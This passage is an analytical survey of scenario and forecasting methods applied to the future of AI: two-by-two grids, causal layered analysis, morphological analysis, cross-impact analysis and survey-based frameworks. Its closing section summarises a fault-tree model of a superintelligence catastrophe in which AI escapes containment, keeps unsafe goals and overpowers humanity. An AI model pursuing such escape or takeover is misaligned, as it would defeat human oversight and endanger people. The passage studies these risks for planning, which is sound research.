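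The ministry's grid also leaves out human enhancement, even though safe drugs or implants that improve memory could change the purpose of a university course if they became common.

### Dator's four kinds of future

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, secured contrast in another way. He held that the many stories people tell about the future fall into four types: growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. A team using his scheme writes one of each, whatever its members expect. For machine and human intelligence, the four could be:

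- Growth: AI makes companies more productive, while schools, markets and governments keep roughly their present form.
- Collapse: a war over chip factories, a financial crash or a disaster caused by AI ends progress, and people lose services that they had come to rely on machines to run.
- Discipline: society limits machine intelligence to protect something it values more, such as safety or human judgement in the courts, and accepts slower growth.
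- Transformation: machines or enhanced people become so capable that work, government and perhaps the idea of a person change beyond recognition.

The ministry's grid has no separate place for collapse or discipline. Both a catastrophe, such as a war that destroyed the chip factories, and a choice, such as a law that restricted AI research, would count as slow progress. With Dator's types, the team would have had to consider each.

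However, the labels depend on who applies them. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, point out that rapid progress in AI could look like growth to a technologist and collapse to someone who studies the labour market. A team therefore has to say whose growth or collapse it is describing. The label "transformation" also gives writers little help in deciding what the new world would be like, and they would want that help most when writing about superintelligence.

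### Causal layered analysis

Other futurists start by examining the society that produces claims about technology. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist, introduced causal layered analysis in the 1990s to examine the assumptions behind a statement about the future. The analyst works down through four layers, which the table applies to the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world.

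| Layer | What the analyst looks for | In this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Headlines, statistics and slogans | Newspapers rank countries by their best AI models. |
| Systemic causes | Economic, technical and political causes | Investors reward the leading company, armed forces fear surprise, and governments restrict the sale of chips. |
| Worldview | Beliefs that most participants share | Intelligence is a single quantity, more of it brings more power, and states are natural rivals. |
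| Myth or metaphor | Images and old stories | Countries are running a race with one finishing line. |

The analyst then changes something in a deep layer and works back up. Suppose people thought of superintelligence as a dam above a valley shared by every country. They would worry mainly about a failure that harmed everyone, and less about who had built the dam. Governments with this worldview might set up joint inspections and share information about faults. Newspapers would report those faults instead of which country is ahead. This second scenario has different values and institutions from the first, even if the technology advances at the same speed.

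Teams that draw a two-by-two grid tend to stay in the upper layers of causal layered analysis. A team that contrasts "concentrated" with "dispersed", for instance, assumes that intelligence is something to own. But causal layered analysis cannot show whether the original claim is true. If the first country to build superintelligence could gain an unbeatable lead, a better metaphor would not remove the danger, though it might help governments agree on how to avoid it. Analysts also choose the metaphors, so two analysts could find quite different myths beneath the same headline.

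### Pairing scenarios of AI with scenarios of society

Virmajoki, of the University of Turku's Finland Futures Research Centre, and Laakkonen, of Oulu University of Applied Sciences, want futurists to write two sets of scenarios and then combine them. They explain why with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, as World War II was ending and the Cold War was about to begin. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science had been ready in the early 1930s.

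The bomb would then have arrived during the Great Depression, as extremist movements were gaining power. Germany might have sought it for its rearmament, and Japan for its conquests in Asia. War might have come sooner and been worse, or fear of the bomb might have prevented war. The two researchers do not claim to know which. They conclude that nobody can work out a technology's effects from the technology alone, because the same device has different effects in different societies and times.

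Their "dual approach" turns this into a procedure. A team first writes several scenarios of a context, which could be the whole world, a university or a small group, by whatever method it prefers. It separately writes scenarios of how AI develops. Then it "injects" each AI scenario into each context scenario and asks what would happen and whether the combination is plausible. Three AI scenarios and four context scenarios would give twelve combinations. The team considers the short term (up to five years), the medium term (five to fifteen years) and the long term (more than fifteen years).

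Virmajoki and Laakkonen illustrate the approach with AI that groups research papers by content to suggest links between distant fields. In a university that is breaking down barriers between departments, they expect the tool to speed up collaboration and perhaps create new fields, with some risk that researchers rely on it too much. If the university keeps its departments apart, few people use the tool and little changes. A university that wants collaboration but lacks the tool makes slower progress. Even in a university with both, the tool cannot determine who gets scarce research money.

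This example is also a two-by-two, but one axis describes technology and the other describes society. Both of the education ministry's axes described AI, so its team could easily have overlooked how countries with the same systems might differ. The futurist Alex Steffen makes a similar pairing in *Rehearsing the Unprecedented* (2026), which draws on scenarios that combine strong AI with a world heading for 3°C of warming.

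Injection works less well when the technology changes the society before the story ends. Virmajoki and Laakkonen say that the two can evolve together, but their table has no step for AI's effects on the university's structure. The atomic case has a similar gap. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and the American project drew on refugee scientists and a wartime budget. A bomb in the early 1930s would have required a different history of physics and a government willing to pay for it in a depression, so the experiment cannot introduce the bomb earlier without changing other parts of the decade. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge that critics dismiss such alternative histories as speculation, but reply that careful construction can keep them under control.

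### Arbitrary axes and missed futures

Two axes can represent only a small part of what a team knows. A team could choose 36 pairs of axes from the Centre for Future Generations' nine drivers. The drivers have 512 possible combinations, and whichever pair the team chose, each quadrant would cover 128 of them, but its story would describe only one. Teams that want to consider the other combinations need a method that lists and filters them.

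Published scenario sets use different axes. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses progress in AI with workforce skills. Another World Economic Forum paper also offers four futures for 2030, but crosses technology with geoeconomics, meaning states' use of trade and finance against one another. That difference is easy to defend because one paper is about jobs and the other about the global economy, and the right axes depend on the question. The objection is stronger when two teams ask the same question but rank the drivers differently, because the method offers no way to decide which ranking is better. A team can at least draw a second grid from its own list of drivers and check whether it would still make the same decision.

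Practitioners acknowledge the other objection, that the future may match none of the four stories. FoAM warns that the two-by-two tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present, rarely radical breaks from it, and that reality usually combines elements of several quadrants. FoAM values the technique mainly for organising conversations about the present and the very near future, though teams also apply it to superintelligence.

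Schwartz and Ogilvy answer, much as Kahn did, that scenarios are not predictions, and compare them to hypotheses that bring out the risks and opportunities in a decision. This is a good answer when a plan that worked in four imagined worlds also works in a fifth that nobody imagined, as the ministry's movable university places might. It fails when all the stories share the same mistake, for example if they all wrongly assume that people stay in control of their machines.

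Wack's success also fits this answer badly. Shell was prepared for 1973 largely because its planners had worked out that the oil price would rise, which is close to an undated forecast. The contrasting stories helped them persuade managers who did not want to believe it. FoAM can take a group through the two-by-two in half a day, but Wack's team spent years studying oil producers and consumers before it knew which stories to abandon.

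## Listing every combination and removing the inconsistent ones

Morphological analysis lets a team with nine drivers keep all of them instead of picking two. The team lists every combination of the drivers' states and removes those that could not happen. This also turns up combinations that nobody would have thought to write, because people who start from a story tend to put together things they already associate. Many writers have imagined an AI arms race between the United States and China, and many have imagined a treaty between them, but few would think to write about both at once. A full list includes that combination, so the team has to decide whether it is impossible or only unfamiliar.

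### Zwicky's method and the pairwise check

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed general morphological analysis, or GMA. He used it to classify astronomical objects, design aircraft propulsion systems and study the legal aspects of space travel. In *Applications of GMA*, Álvarez and Ritchey (2015) quote his view that problems mixing technical, political, psychological and ethical factors are beyond the power of ordinary experts.

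The number of combinations is the product of the number of states each driver has. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven drivers with six states each, which make 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations, too many for anyone to read. But a combination is inconsistent if any two of its states contradict each other, so the team can check pairs of states instead. Seven drivers form 21 pairs, and each pair of drivers has 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of states, so the team judges 756 pairs of states in total. Rejecting one of them removes all 7,776 combinations that contain it. Ritchey reports that this check can shrink a typical set of combinations by 90% or even 99%.

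A team can reject a pair on different grounds, which Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, illustrates from projects for governments and research centres:

- **Logical:** the two states contradict each other by definition. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality.
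- **Empirical:** the pair conflicts with what people know about the world. A study of disasters in Japan ruled out preventing earthquakes, because nobody can yet do it.
- **Normative:** the team considers the pair ineffective or wrong. Ritchey wants analysts to use this ground with care and to label it clearly, since readers could otherwise mistake an unwelcome future for an impossible one.

Ritchey also warns against counting the same constraint twice. Two drivers may limit each other only through a third. If the team also bans a direct pairing of the two, it may remove possible combinations.

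### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre for Future Generations chose this method for its 2025 study because it can handle more than two axes and because Norwegian security planners had already used it. The table lists the study's nine yes-or-no conditions.

| Condition | The world meets it when |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. |
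| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse. |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work. |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. |
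| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations. |
| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win an AI race. |
| Safety treaty | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree binding limits on developing powerful models. |

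The 512 combinations of these conditions contain only 144 different pairs of states. The Centre published four exclusion rules, some of them terse, but no running total, so the counts below are a reconstruction.

| Exclusion rule | Calculation | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No escalating rivalry without automated AI R&D | 512 × 3/4 | 384 |
| No clear front-runner with a narrow US lead and no treaty | 384 × 7/8 | 336 |
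| No open-weight models with effective guardrails | 336 × 3/4 | 252 |
| Alignment does not vary where AI R&D is not automated | 252 − 42 | 210 |

Two conditions have four joint settings, so a rule that bans one of them leaves three-quarters of the combinations. The front-runner rule bans one of the eight joint settings of three conditions, which leaves seven-eighths. The alignment rule needs a separate count because it applies only to combinations without automated R&D, and the rivalry rule has already removed some of those. Of the 252 combinations that remain before the alignment rule is applied, 84 lack automated R&D. Fixing alignment in those removes half of them, leaving 210 in total. Multiplication gives the same total. R&D, rivalry and alignment have five permitted joint settings, the front-runner, US lead and treaty have seven, open weights and guardrails have three, and useful agents,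 which appear in no rule, have two, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The Centre's shorthand for the open-weight rule refers to open-weight models with weak guardrails, which is the opposite of the setting it intended. Its explanation shows that it wanted to keep the cases of misuse. The number of combinations is the same either way.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The Centre's researchers narrowed down the remaining 210 combinations by judgement, without a further rule. They looked for worlds that they thought policymakers had to consider, and grouped similar combinations around each. For instance, they took a world with automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty as the typical setting for conflict between the United States and China. They then asked whether adding open-weight models or solving alignment would change what a government should do. If not, they merged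 the variation into another story.

This produced ten narratives. The Centre had expected to write about that many, partly to avoid overwhelming its readers, so the total does not show how many distinct futures the conditions allow. The researchers wrote each narrative year by year, and several share the same opening up to the event where they diverge.

Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on the drafts, and some comments changed the scenarios. The researchers had assumed that a government-backed arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers thought it might settle into a long stand-off, so "Arms Race" now has an ending for each. The Centre also gave its "Take-off" scenario an ending with many competing developers after Chinese companies released strong open-weight models.

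The Centre for Future Generations published five main scenarios with two endings each, and chose not to give them likelihoods. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. The other three are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". The Centre estimated the size of the largest training runs only after it had the stories, so the estimates played no part in selecting the scenarios. It assumed that growth would start at 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in Take-off, and slow over time in both.

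### What the exclusion rules left out

The front-runner rule works if the leading company is American. A company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, so the US lead cannot be narrow. But if a Chinese company is a year ahead, the best American developer is behind. That literally counts as "less than 1 year ahead", so the rule removes this scenario unless there is a treaty. The Centre's stated reason for the rule is that companies currently lead AI development, but that has no bearing on which country the leading company comes from.

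The Centre could avoid this by recording a Chinese lead as "no narrow US lead", but a commanding American lead has the same code, and a government in Brussels or Washington would respond very differently to the two. A driver with three states (a wide American lead, a narrow one, and China ahead) would have distinguished them and raised the starting number of combinations from 512 to 768.

The same rule shows a limit of checking only pairs. No two of the three conditions conflict on their own. For example, a clear front-runner is compatible with a narrow US lead if the front-runner is an international consortium under a treaty. The Centre noticed the problem because it also checked some groups of three. Checking every group of three would have taken 672 judgements, more than the 512 needed to read every combination.

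The rivalry rule is a doubtful empirical judgement. The Centre thought AI would probably not become a national security priority until it greatly accelerated its own development. But governments can race towards a technology they only expect, as the United States did when it set up its atomic bomb project before anyone had achieved a controlled chain reaction.

The other two rules remove combinations for lack of relevance rather than inconsistency. The Centre accepted that powerful open-weight models might exist without large-scale misuse, but left such worlds out because misuse mattered more to policymakers. It also treated alignment as less critical where AI R&D is not automated. Applied in the order above, the rivalry and front-runner rules remove 176 combinations as implausible or inconsistent, and these two remove another 126.

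Leaving out the worlds where open-weight models are harmless could mislead the people the scenarios are for. If open-weight models bring disaster in every world that has them, a ban will look wise in every test, and officials will never see its drawbacks. One of the published endings, "A Bright Winter", partly corrects this. In it, open-source models keep prices low and better defences contain cybercrime, though companies release only their older or smaller models.

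The published rules also allow some odd combinations. By the same reconstruction, 84 of the 210 combinations have AI agents that can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine office tasks. Another 48, partly overlapping with the 84, have a binding treaty alongside rival American and Chinese projects to win the race. A sceptical team might ban both pairings, leaving 102 combinations. A more imaginative team might keep the treaty worlds, since governments have signed agreements and cheated before. The count therefore depends heavily on who makes the judgements, but because the Centre published its definitions and rules, an outsider can find the disputed judgements and change them. The two-axis grid does not record the worlds a team rejected.

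### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined morphological analysis with workshops. In 2023 it chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made only 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative, and these appeared in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2025. The eight combinations that lost the vote were still considered possible, because GO-Science judged whether a combination was possible separately from whether to select it. The Centre's rules mix these two judgements.

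The 2026 update scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. "Slow Burn", for example, scores 1 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, 3 for distribution and global cooperation, and 4 for security. The scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. But the office kept many of the 2023 themes, rewrote the stories from new evidence and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities, so it seems to have used the scales mainly to describe the scenarios.

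The office generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to wider adoption. It acknowledges that laws, costs or organisational habits could hold back adoption even of highly capable AI, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A full list of combinations would have included highly capable AI with low adoption, but none of the five published scenarios does, so an official who used only those five could not test a policy against that case.

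### Letting survey ratings choose the combinations

Some teams use a survey instead of a small group to judge each pair. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the kind of developer and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four conditions. The text gives the number of conditions as 47, but the table lists 46, and the stated total of 15,116,544 combinations is based on the 46.

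The researchers asked AI specialists and risk analysts to rate each condition separately, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' ratings. A clustering algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores, and the researchers used the groups to build four scenarios, ranging from the mild "Balancing Act" to the dangerous "Emergence".

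Averaging the likelihood ratings of two conditions does not show whether they fit together. Respondents rated AGI at 51% and a competitive, moderately fast transition to advanced AI at 55%. The average for the pair is 53%, which makes AGI with such a transition more likely than AGI alone. This is impossible, because a combination cannot be more likely than either of its parts. Low capability and a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in capability, contradict each other, yet their ratings of 27% and 45% average to an unremarkable 36%.

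Kilian and colleagues say that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 conditions can form only 1,035 different pairs, and only 981 of those join conditions from different dimensions.

Clustering by score also puts conditions together because respondents found them equally alarming. "Emergence" combines a fast takeoff, an arms race, a date before 2042 and an origin outside the West, all of which scored high for impact. The Centre's rule removed a Chinese front-runner, while this framework places its most dangerous scenario in East or South Asia. Neither team worked out how China or any other Asian country would take the lead. The survey's individual ratings are more useful, and show that respondents worried most about a fast takeoff, an arms race and AI that seeks influence. The researchers would have had to ask about a fast takeoff and an arms race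 together, as cross-impact analysts do, to learn whether the first makes the second more likely.

### Drafting with a language model

A combination is only a row of labels, and somebody has to turn it into a world that readers can imagine. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used Anthropic's language model Claude for part of this work. The technosphere is everything that technology has built, and the researchers wanted to know what traces of it astronomers might detect around other planets. They took the Earth 1,000 years from now as their model and went through these steps:

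1. They described society by its economy, politics and social structure, which gave 16 combinations, and technology by five further factors, which gave 360. Together these made 5,760 possible worlds.
2. Claude gave short arguments for and against each pair of states. The researchers corrected its assessments and scored each pair from 0 to 3 for consistency. Three social and 11 technological combinations survived.
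3. They judged which of the resulting 33 worlds had compatible underlying myths, an idea they took from causal layered analysis. This left 16, which they merged into ten.
4. Claude wrote a description of 300 to 500 words for each of the ten. If a draft broke one of the assumptions, the researchers had it try again, and they then edited and extended the result.

The researchers say that Claude saved significant time but made some mistaken assessments. The study is from 2024, so those mistakes are a poor guide to current models. The researchers' choice of threshold probably mattered more than the mistakes. They kept social pairs that scored 2 or 3 but technological pairs only if they scored 3, so moderately consistent pairs could survive only in the social list. The filtering removed every world without a ruling power and every world whose technology had only large-scale parts.

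Two of the final ten scenarios involve greater intelligence, although no factor measured it. In "Deus Ex Machina", sentient AI leaves Earth to build vast structures across the solar system. In "Transhumanism", enthusiasts merge with biological and synthetic enhancements. The label for the first scenario specified autonomous technology that spreads through space, and sentience was added in the story. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept that other people could build different worlds from the same labels. A pairwise check cannot catch contradictions in details that a writer adds afterwards, so someone has to check the finished story as well. This is true for both human writers and language models, but a language model can add details much faster than a team can check them.

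### Searching for paths as well as end states

All these studies pick an end state and then write a history for it. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe a program of the same name that searches for the histories directly. They write that stories by language models read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent. Their program is a logic-based planner with no language model. An analyst writes down the starting situation, the events that can occur, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the drivers and the maximum number of events. The program then finds every combination of driver states that a story can reach within that limit and returns one story for each.

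A simplified version of Shell's position in 1972 shows how the program differs from morphological analysis. The drivers are whether the oil producers act together and whether there is war in the Middle East, which gives four end states. With at most three events, the program can reach two end states that differ from what Shell expected. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importing economies grow. Reaching the state in which the producers are divided during a war takes at least four events. Morphological analysis would list that state beside the others without showing that it takes more events to reach.

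Each actor in a story must also have a reason for what it does, and each event must connect to the rest. The program rejects stories that end exactly as the organisation expected or leave its concerns unchanged.

The researchers tried the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible end states. Stories of up to five events reached eight of these states, which together involved wars between five pairs. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had. The researchers present this result as an illustration, and it is limited as evidence because they wrote the rules after the wars and chose countries that had fought in them.

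The program can also reach a correct end state through a poor story. It arrived at Russia's invasion of Ukraine through a chain in which Ukraine appealed to Iran for help and then threatened Russia. In a second trial, on shipping through the Suez Canal, it found that container lines would divert their ships but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because reaching them took more than five events. The program cannot include an event that the analyst left out, and longer stories take more computing time and memory.

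A planner of this kind could work out which of the Centre's 210 combinations can be reached from the present and how many events each would take. But someone would first have to specify what leads governments to sign a treaty or a company to release its best model, and experts disagree about those causes at least as much as they disagree about which conditions can coexist.

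## Estimating how one development changes the odds of another

Checking pairs of developments for consistency can show whether two could coexist, but not how much one helps or hinders the other. AI that runs laboratory research might bring memory implants forward by decades. It might also make them pointless, if people could ask a machine to remember for them. A strict law on experiments could hold back both the AI and the implants. Forecasting each development separately and then combining the forecasts, as Gordon and Helmer did for their worlds of 1984 and 2000, leaves out these links.

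### From a card game to a matrix

Gordon and Helmer tried to fill this gap in 1966, two years after their Delphi study. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that they first used the idea in a card game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark its hundredth anniversary. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. The events that had happened by the end of the game formed a scenario. Players could also "invest" in a future they wanted, and sometimes the best choice was to invest in an earlier event that made the desired one more likely.

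In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play the game many times over. The later procedure has six steps:

1. The analyst lists the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each will happen by a given year.
3. For every pair, they also answer the question "If this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one?" The answers fill a matrix.
4. The analyst checks whether the answers fit together.
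5. A computer plays through the matrix many times and counts how often each event occurs.
6. The analyst changes a probability or adds a policy, then runs the program again to see what else changes.

The probabilities in the second step can mean two different things. Some analysts ask experts to judge each event as if none of the others had happened, then use the simulation to add the effects of the links. Others ask experts to allow for all the other events from the start. The check in the fourth step applies only to estimates that already allow for the other events.

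### The coherence test

Let B be the arrival by 2040 of AI that can do most neuroscience research unaided, and let A be the arrival by 2050 of a safe implant that improves healthy people's memory. The implant can arrive either with the AI or without it. These two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total:

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)(1 − P(B))

Here P(A|B) means the probability of A if B occurs. Suppose the experts give the implant a 50% chance and the AI a 40% chance, and say that the implant's chance would be 80% if the AI arrived. Rearranging the formula gives the implant's chance without the AI:

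P(A|not B) = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.3

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imagined futures. The AI arrives in 40 of them, and 32 of those also have the implant. The implant arrives in 50 futures altogether, so the other 18 must be among the 60 without the AI, or 30% of them. If the two technologies were unrelated, both would arrive in 20 futures instead of 32.

Suppose the experts give the AI a 70% chance and leave their other answers alone. The AI then arrives in 70 of 100 futures, and 56 of those have the implant, which is more than the 50 they allowed in total. The formula gives −0.2 for the implant's chance without the AI, which is impossible, so the experts' answers contradict each other. They could lower the implant's chance with the AI from 80% to about 71%, raise its overall chance to at least 56%, or lower the AI's chance to 62.5%.

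Since P(A|not B) has to lie between 0 and 1, the permitted range for P(A|B) is:

(P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

Gordon lets the experts decide which answer to change, and sees what they learn in doing so as one of the method's main benefits.

Answers can pass this test and still conflict, because the experts also estimate the reverse effect. The chance that both events occur is the same whichever one the calculation starts from, so P(A|B)P(B) must equal P(B|A)P(A). Gordon's own worked example, on the chemical industry, breaks this rule. It gives sixfold growth in the use of plastics a 15% chance and greater government intervention in innovation a 20% chance. Growth in plastics raises the chance of intervention to 30%, while intervention lowers the chance of growth to 10%. The 30% estimate implies a 4.5% chance of both events, but the 10% estimate implies a 2% chance.

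Both judgements make sense as statements about causes, since more plastic could provoke regulation and regulation could then hold plastic back. But they can't both hold as conditional probabilities, because if learning that A has happened makes B more likely, learning that B has happened must also make A more likely. Experts who are asked for probabilities may well answer a question about causes instead, and a questionnaire that doesn't specify which event comes first makes this confusion more likely. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the conditions a set of probabilities must meet to be admissible and expressed misgivings about the practice of the time.

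### Running the simulation

In each run, the computer picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the chances of the remaining events and picks another, until it has decided every event. Gordon adjusts odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so no adjustment can push a chance above 100%. In the implant example, the AI's arrival raises the implant's odds from 1 to 4, so the computer multiplies them by 4 if the AI arrives. It multiplies them by about 0.43 if the AI does not. When the probabilities for the two events are coherent, the implant still happens in about 50% of runs.

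The random order distorts the results when an analyst tests a policy. Suppose a government could guarantee the AI's arrival. The experts said the implant would then have an 80% chance. But in half the runs the computer settles the implant first, at 50%, so the overall result is about 65%. The chemical example has the same flaw. The experts thought that if computers took over much of chemical research, the chance of declining returns on conventional research would fall from 20% to 5%. When Gordon made the computing event certain, the simulation returned 13%, roughly halfway between the two. Settling the tested event first in every run would avoid this distortion.

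### Scores instead of probabilities

Some critics thought expert opinion too rough for elaborate calculations with probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 to overcome practical difficulties with the older methods. As Weimer-Jehle explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst then takes a combination of states and adds up the scores that each state receives from the others. A combination is consistent if no driver has an alternative state with a higher total. If *C*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *b*) is the score that state *a* of driver *i* gives to state *b* of driver *j*, a consistent combination *z* satisfies this condition for every driver *j* and every alternative state *l*:

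Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

The table shows invented scores for three drivers with two states each. It lists only one state of each driver as a target. The other state receives the same score with the sign reversed.

| If this is the case | Effect on fast AI progress | Effect on common human enhancement | Effect on strict AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast | – | +2 | +1 |
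| AI progress is slow | – | −2 | −1 |
| Enhancement is common | +1 | – | −2 |
| Enhancement is rare | −1 | – | +2 |
| Rules are strict | −3 | −1 | – |
| Rules are loose | +2 | +1 | – |

These scores assume that fast AI progress frightens people into wanting strict rules, but that enhanced people worry less because they feel better able to keep up with machines. When fast progress is combined with common enhancement and strict rules, it receives +1 from enhancement and −3 from the rules, a total of −2. Slow progress therefore scores higher, at +2, and the combination fails. With loose rules instead, the totals are +3 for fast progress, +3 for common enhancement and +1 for loose rules, so the combination passes. Of the eight combinations, the only other one that passes has slow progress, rare enhancement and strict rules.

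Fast progress directly favours strict rules, but it appears only with loose ones because its indirect effect through enhancement is stronger. People find indirect effects like this hard to work out in their heads. The result also depends on a single doubtful score, the −2. If enhancement didn't calm people's fears, that score would be 0 and the fast world would no longer pass.

This filter is much stricter than a pairwise consistency check. Fast AI progress, rare enhancement and loose rules can coexist, and together they describe 2026 fairly well. Cross-impact balances reject the combination because fast AI progress and loose rules should both make enhancement more common. The method therefore finds worlds that could last, but it can miss transitions that might go on for decades.

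Weimer-Jehle also describes ways of following an inconsistent world as it adjusts. The earlier example starts with fast progress, common enhancement and strict rules. If AI developers respond first, progress slows, enhancement becomes rare, and the world settles under strict rules. If lawmakers respond first, they loosen the rules and the world settles with fast progress. If all the drivers adjust at once, after three steps the world is back where it began, and it never settles. So the order in which institutions react can matter as much as the scores.

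*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) uses this kind of adjustment to build a scenario that spans several periods. The analyst makes a separate matrix for each period, finds the consistent world that the most starting combinations lead to, and joins these worlds into a chain. Zhao calls the chain the most probable path, but counting starting combinations treats them all as equally likely, and the method doesn't require one period's world to lead to the next. Zhao acknowledges that an extremely good world could directly follow an extremely bad one, and suggests that analysts add their own weights.

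### Applications to AI

Most work with cross-impact balances concerns energy, climate and sustainability, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre where the method began. *A methodology for consistent scenario construction* (Thompson, 2026) combines the method with crowdsourced judgements to build scenarios of how universities adopt AI.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) encourage AI developers to use cross-impact analysis before important decisions, such as releasing a model. A company could list possible releases by its rivals, new rounds of investment and the founding of new competitors, and ask experts how its own release would change the chance of each. They want companies to try asking for probabilities instead of scores. One of their examples is a 2016 study in which Kim and colleagues found that some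 of the technologies needed for humanoid robots were much more closely linked than others.

They also count the survey by Kilian and colleagues as cross-impact analysis, but its respondents rated each condition independently. Kilian and colleagues did calculate correlations between the ratings, including 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer, and −0.9 between accelerants of AI progress and international governance. A correlation shows only that the ratings vary together, perhaps because some respondents rate everything as likely.

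### Mapping routes to human-level AI

A matrix of probabilities does not show the routes by which one advance leads to another. Thirteen experts tried to map those routes for human-level AI at a workshop in 2009. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the organisers wanted a step-by-step roadmap, but the researchers tended to favour routes that matched their own work. The group ended up with seven milestones, ranging from learning to play video games to holding down ordinary jobs. The organisers compared the problem to a mountain with many paths, where nobody can tell which is easiest until they reach the top.

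Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed using scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed. About 20 people meet for several days and produce 30 to 50 small scenarios, compared with two to eight in a traditional set. They draw these as a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each scenario is complete in itself but is also part of a larger one and contains smaller ones. For instance, "AI learns from a few examples" could be part of "AI does scientific research" and contain several possible advances in memory. A related technique, the fuzzy cognitive map, gives each arrow a weight so that a computer can trace the effects of a change.

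Gruetzemacher and Paradice's main evidence for the new technique was the failure of the old one, which is a weak argument because 20 researchers could favour their own routes just as 13 did. But a network can show rival routes side by side, so participants don't have to agree on one. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed the technique but did not offer a finished map. Cremer and Whittlestone later drew a causal map of milestones on the way to transformative AI, which Koessler and Schuett describe. On that map, memory, internal representations and the ability to account for things that cannot be observed stood out as especially important, and so as possible warning signs.

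### Fault trees for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. They put the unwanted outcome at the top and work down through its possible causes. An AND gate means that every cause below it has to occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the technique to AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. At the top of their tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

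- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a "seed AI" that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. The creation of a seed AI, by contrast, has six alternative routes below it. Four involve new designs, including general AI and an AI that specialises in AI research. The other two are whole brain emulation and a category for anything else. If each route independently had a 10% chance of succeeding, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did.

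Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. Anyone who adds probabilities will have to estimate how one event changes the odds of another, which is the problem cross-impact analysis addresses. For example, a company in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, so if one failed, the other would be more likely to fail too.

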